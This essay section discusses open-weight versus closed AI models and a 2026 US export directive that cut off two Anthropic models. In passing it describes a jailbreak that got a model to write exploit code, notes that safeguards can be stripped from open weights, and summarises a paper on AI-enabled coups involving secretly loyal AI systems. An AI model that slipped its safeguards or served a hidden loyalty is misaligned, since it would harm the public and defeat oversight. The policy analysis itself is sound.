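Open weights protect users well against losing access to a model, because nobody can delete the copy on a hospital's own machine. They protect less well against shared flaws, because different open models can be built on the same one. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government all build on Alibaba's Qwen. A weakness in Qwen could carry over into all three. The developer of a closed model can also repair a flaw for every customer at once, whereas each owner of an open copy has to install the repair.

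### Access for safety researchers

Researchers need a model's weights to retrain it freely or examine its inner workings. Hossain and colleagues, for example, could test 21 models for tamper resistance because the weights were public. Researchers studying a closed model depend on the developer's terms, which can change or be unclear. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it initially obscured when certain safeguards were acting on the model's answers. AI researchers objected, and the company apologised, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher who doesn't know a safeguard has altered an answer can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

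Outsiders find important problems in closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But a government institute and one of the world's largest companies can get access more easily than a university group can. Researchers could still use older open models under a ban on new ones. The ban would mainly hurt research that requires the weights of the strongest models, because results from weaker models may not apply to them.

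### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of selected defenders could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

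Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

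The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three earlier advisory opinions, it had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

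The security concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not publish evidence against it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but these reports come from anonymous sources.

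On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), these were more than 100 American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few selected defenders |
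| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Over 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | The approved American organisations |

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had by then added a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. These are reasonable commitments to ask of an AI company, but officials obtained them while keeping its main product off the market, under a procedure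 with no public conditions for its return.

### Discretion and lost access for defenders

The Commerce Department had often sent private letters of this kind to restrict chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and says it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. In February, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was.

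No published evidence settles whether the directive was a sound security judgement or retaliation. According to Mayer Brown, two weeks after the directive a second developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Graylin and Rosenwasser identify the other restricted model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The request to a second developer counts against simple retaliation. But outsiders should not have to guess at motives, as they must when officials keep both the order and its evidence private.

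Defenders lost access along with everyone else. In an open letter dated 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The approved American organisations were without Mythos 5 for two weeks. This may not have delayed many repairs, because maintainers already had far more reported flaws than they could fix and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many repairs were delayed.

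Foreign defenders waited longer for access. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, had reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. Leaving foreign defenders out also carries a risk for Americans, who use much of the same software.

The episode cannot show whether restricting open weights is wise. Anthropic could switch off both models only because it had not published their weights. Unlike that shutdown, a ban on publishing weights takes away nothing that people already use. The episode also does not show how much damage attackers would do with an open version of Mythos 5.

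But it does show what users risk if closed services are their only option. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it with a promise of borderless access. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. Nobody can train such a model overnight, so at most Z.ai changed its timing and advertising in response. Still, the advantage it advertised was real. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost it in an evening on 12 June, while one using a downloaded model would have been unaffected.

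### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

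Companies have good reason to be careful with these functions. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Before Astra, OpenAI already gave unrestricted cyber access only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. Anthropic was working on a similar programme but gave no date.

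Restricting a few functions harms users much less than the June directive did. A law firm can still use Astra to draft contracts, and because OpenAI set the limits before release, nobody lost a tool they already relied on. But a hospital's security team that isn't on the approved list can't use the restricted functions, and a private company decides whether to add it. This is tolerable as long as the hospital can turn to another supplier or to an open model. If all the leading companies used the same list and governments also banned strong open models, a hospital left off the list would have no alternative.

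### Why free weights may spread less power than they promise

Free weights remove the need for permission, but they do not give everyone the same ability to use a model. On the assumptions used earlier, running a trillion-parameter model takes 16 advanced chips and costs $34,560 a month. A hospital might afford that, but a company with 160,000 such chips could run 10,000 copies and get roughly 10,000 times as much work done.

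Those chips are concentrated in a few countries. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. It also cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip AI uses. A user elsewhere who cannot buy chips has to rent them abroad from a company that can end the contract. Open release therefore moves some power from AI developers to the owners of chips and data centres, who may be the same companies.

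A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Its owner can keep using it indefinitely but depends on a developer to publish a newer one, and the Chinese government could one day use its draft export controls to stop Chinese companies from publishing new models.

Smaller models weaken this objection because they can run on ordinary computers. A clinic that wants to summarise patient records may get all the independence it needs from a small model on its own machine. The difference in computing power matters much more in a struggle against a government or a large company, for example over a country's computer networks.

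### Countries without their own models

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for open weights from the position of countries that cannot train leading models. These countries can either adapt a downloaded model to their own language and laws or send their citizens' data to a foreign company. Gomes argues that falling prices will not solve this problem. Prices have fallen most for running existing models, while training remains expensive, and countries that use a cheap foreign service still send their citizens' data to a foreign company.

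He mainly argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move risk elsewhere, as people use AI through informal channels, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had banned. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a ban on publishing weights. Customers' move to Chinese open models is more relevant, but the Manhattan Institute attributes it largely to price.

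Gomes accepts that the weights that give a country independence also let an attacker remove the safeguards. He concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks when capabilities are extreme. His remedy is to build controls into AI chips, so that owners can prove how they use them without revealing private data. He proposes three initial rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
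- The most capable models would run only on verified machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report regularly that they comply, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

These rules fit poorly with his case for openness. A model that nobody can copy without authorisation is not really open-weight. Recording large training runs would not catch someone who removes a model's refusals because, as Gomes points out, that takes very little computing. Older chips would remain outside the system for years. Whoever controlled the rules could also shut down a rival company or a political opponent. To prevent this, Gomes wants several parties to approve any enforcement action, tamper-evident logs open to independent audit, rules that expire unless renewed, and formal seats for civil society groups. Those safeguards would be useful in any system of AI controls,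 including one without special chips.

### Exclusive access and coups

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper, that AI systems able to do these people's work would remove this obstacle. They worry that heads of government or leaders of AI companies could stage such a coup. One danger is that a small group could have exclusive access to the AI capabilities most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Another is that AI systems could be built to be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.

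The concern about exclusive access supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions concentrate power. Between 26 June and 1 July 2026, the American government and the companies it had approved could use Mythos 5, while the public could use neither that model nor Fable 5. Nobody seized power in those five days, and present systems cannot replace an army. The argument is about future systems, so no actual case can test it.

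The paper's remedies do not depend on open weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, be open about what their systems can do, set rules against helping with coups, and check their models for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, strengthen the legislature's technical expertise, and avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

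A parliament, the courts and rival companies could have access to a model that terrorists cannot download. Sharing access this way would probably protect better against a coup than publishing an older model while one group kept the newest to itself. It would help a foreign hospital or a small business less, because they might still not have access.

### Disasters and emergency powers

Weak defences can also concentrate power, because frightened people accept controls they would otherwise reject. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans until 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point when they note that the public accepted wider government powers after dynamite made terrorism easier.

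If someone used an altered open model to start a deadly epidemic, governments might ban open models indefinitely and monitor laboratories, computers and private messages. Bostrom considers an extreme version of this monitoring, in which surveillance is constant. People who value open models because they spread power therefore have a strong reason to prevent such a disaster.

Whether this justifies restrictions depends on how much they reduce the risk. Suppose a ten-year restriction cuts the annual chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 percent. The chance of at least one disaster over the decade falls from 18.3 to 9.6 percent, or by 8.7 percentage points. Leaving aside the lives saved, the restriction would reduce the expected loss of freedom only if the emergency powers would do more than 11 times as much harm to freedom as the restriction itself. That is plausible for a rule that delays a few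 models by six months, but much less plausible for a permanent licensing system that covers everyone who trains a model.

Governments can also take such powers without a disaster. The June directive followed a report from researchers, not a known attack. If a restriction fails to prevent an attack, the public may end up with both the restriction and the emergency powers. Better hospitals, stockpiles and software reduce the harm of a disaster without giving anyone control over who may use AI.

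### Legal limits on licensing weights

The First Amendment's protection of speech may prevent the US government from banning the publication of model weights. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before it is published, but whether model weights count as speech is an open question.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to communicate ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sharing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, treating language models as pure speech. Restrictions would then face strict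 scrutiny, which requires the government to show that they serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary.

The difference may matter less in a well-designed system. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor has to justify the ban, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. These requirements would have made an order like the one in June much easier to challenge.

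### Designs that limit the cost

A law could set out in advance when officials may restrict a model. Anthropic wants this for its own products. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion.

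Criteria for open weights would have to differ, because an attacker can remove the safeguards entirely. Officials would need to assess what a skilled person could make the published model do, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and how far that exceeds what available models can already do. Anthropic is also drafting its criteria with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Legislators should take these companies' technical advice without letting a few large companies write the rules for their smaller competitors.

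Time limits would force officials to justify a restriction again. A law could let each restriction lapse after, say, 90 days unless the government presents new evidence. It could also end a restriction as soon as a comparable open model makes it pointless.

Appeals have to be fast, because a ruling after a year comes too late for a developer whose model will be out of date by then. A judge can let a closed model keep running during a short appeal, since the developer can still switch it off if the government wins. Weights cannot be recalled once they are published, so it makes more sense to delay publication until the judge has ruled.

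Independent evaluation would help both officials and judges. Anthropic says that government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but those researchers work for the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, leading AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, says an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it. An evaluator would be more credible if it had its own budget and answered to neither the company nor the department that issues the orders.

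The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This could give hospitals and small companies a steady supply of models. But the exemption would also make it easier for the largest developers to act together, so regulators would have to limit it strictly to security.

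Wide access for defenders would reduce the harm from any remaining restrictions. In a letter published by Rep. Latta's office, members of Congress asked the administration to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders should have better models than attackers, and that equal access is a bad outcome. That is a good reason to give defenders a head start, but a list of about 100 organisations leaves out most hospitals, schools and volunteer programmers. Associations of hospitals and power companies could help choose who gets access, under published rules, so that no single company or official decides.

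Small organisations may gain more from what a model finds than from using the model themselves. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to give defenders information about threats and fixes, according to S&P Global (2026). If someone else has used Mythos 5 to find the flaws in a rural hospital's software, and the software's maker has fixed them, the hospital does not need permission to use the model, though it still needs someone to install the fixes.
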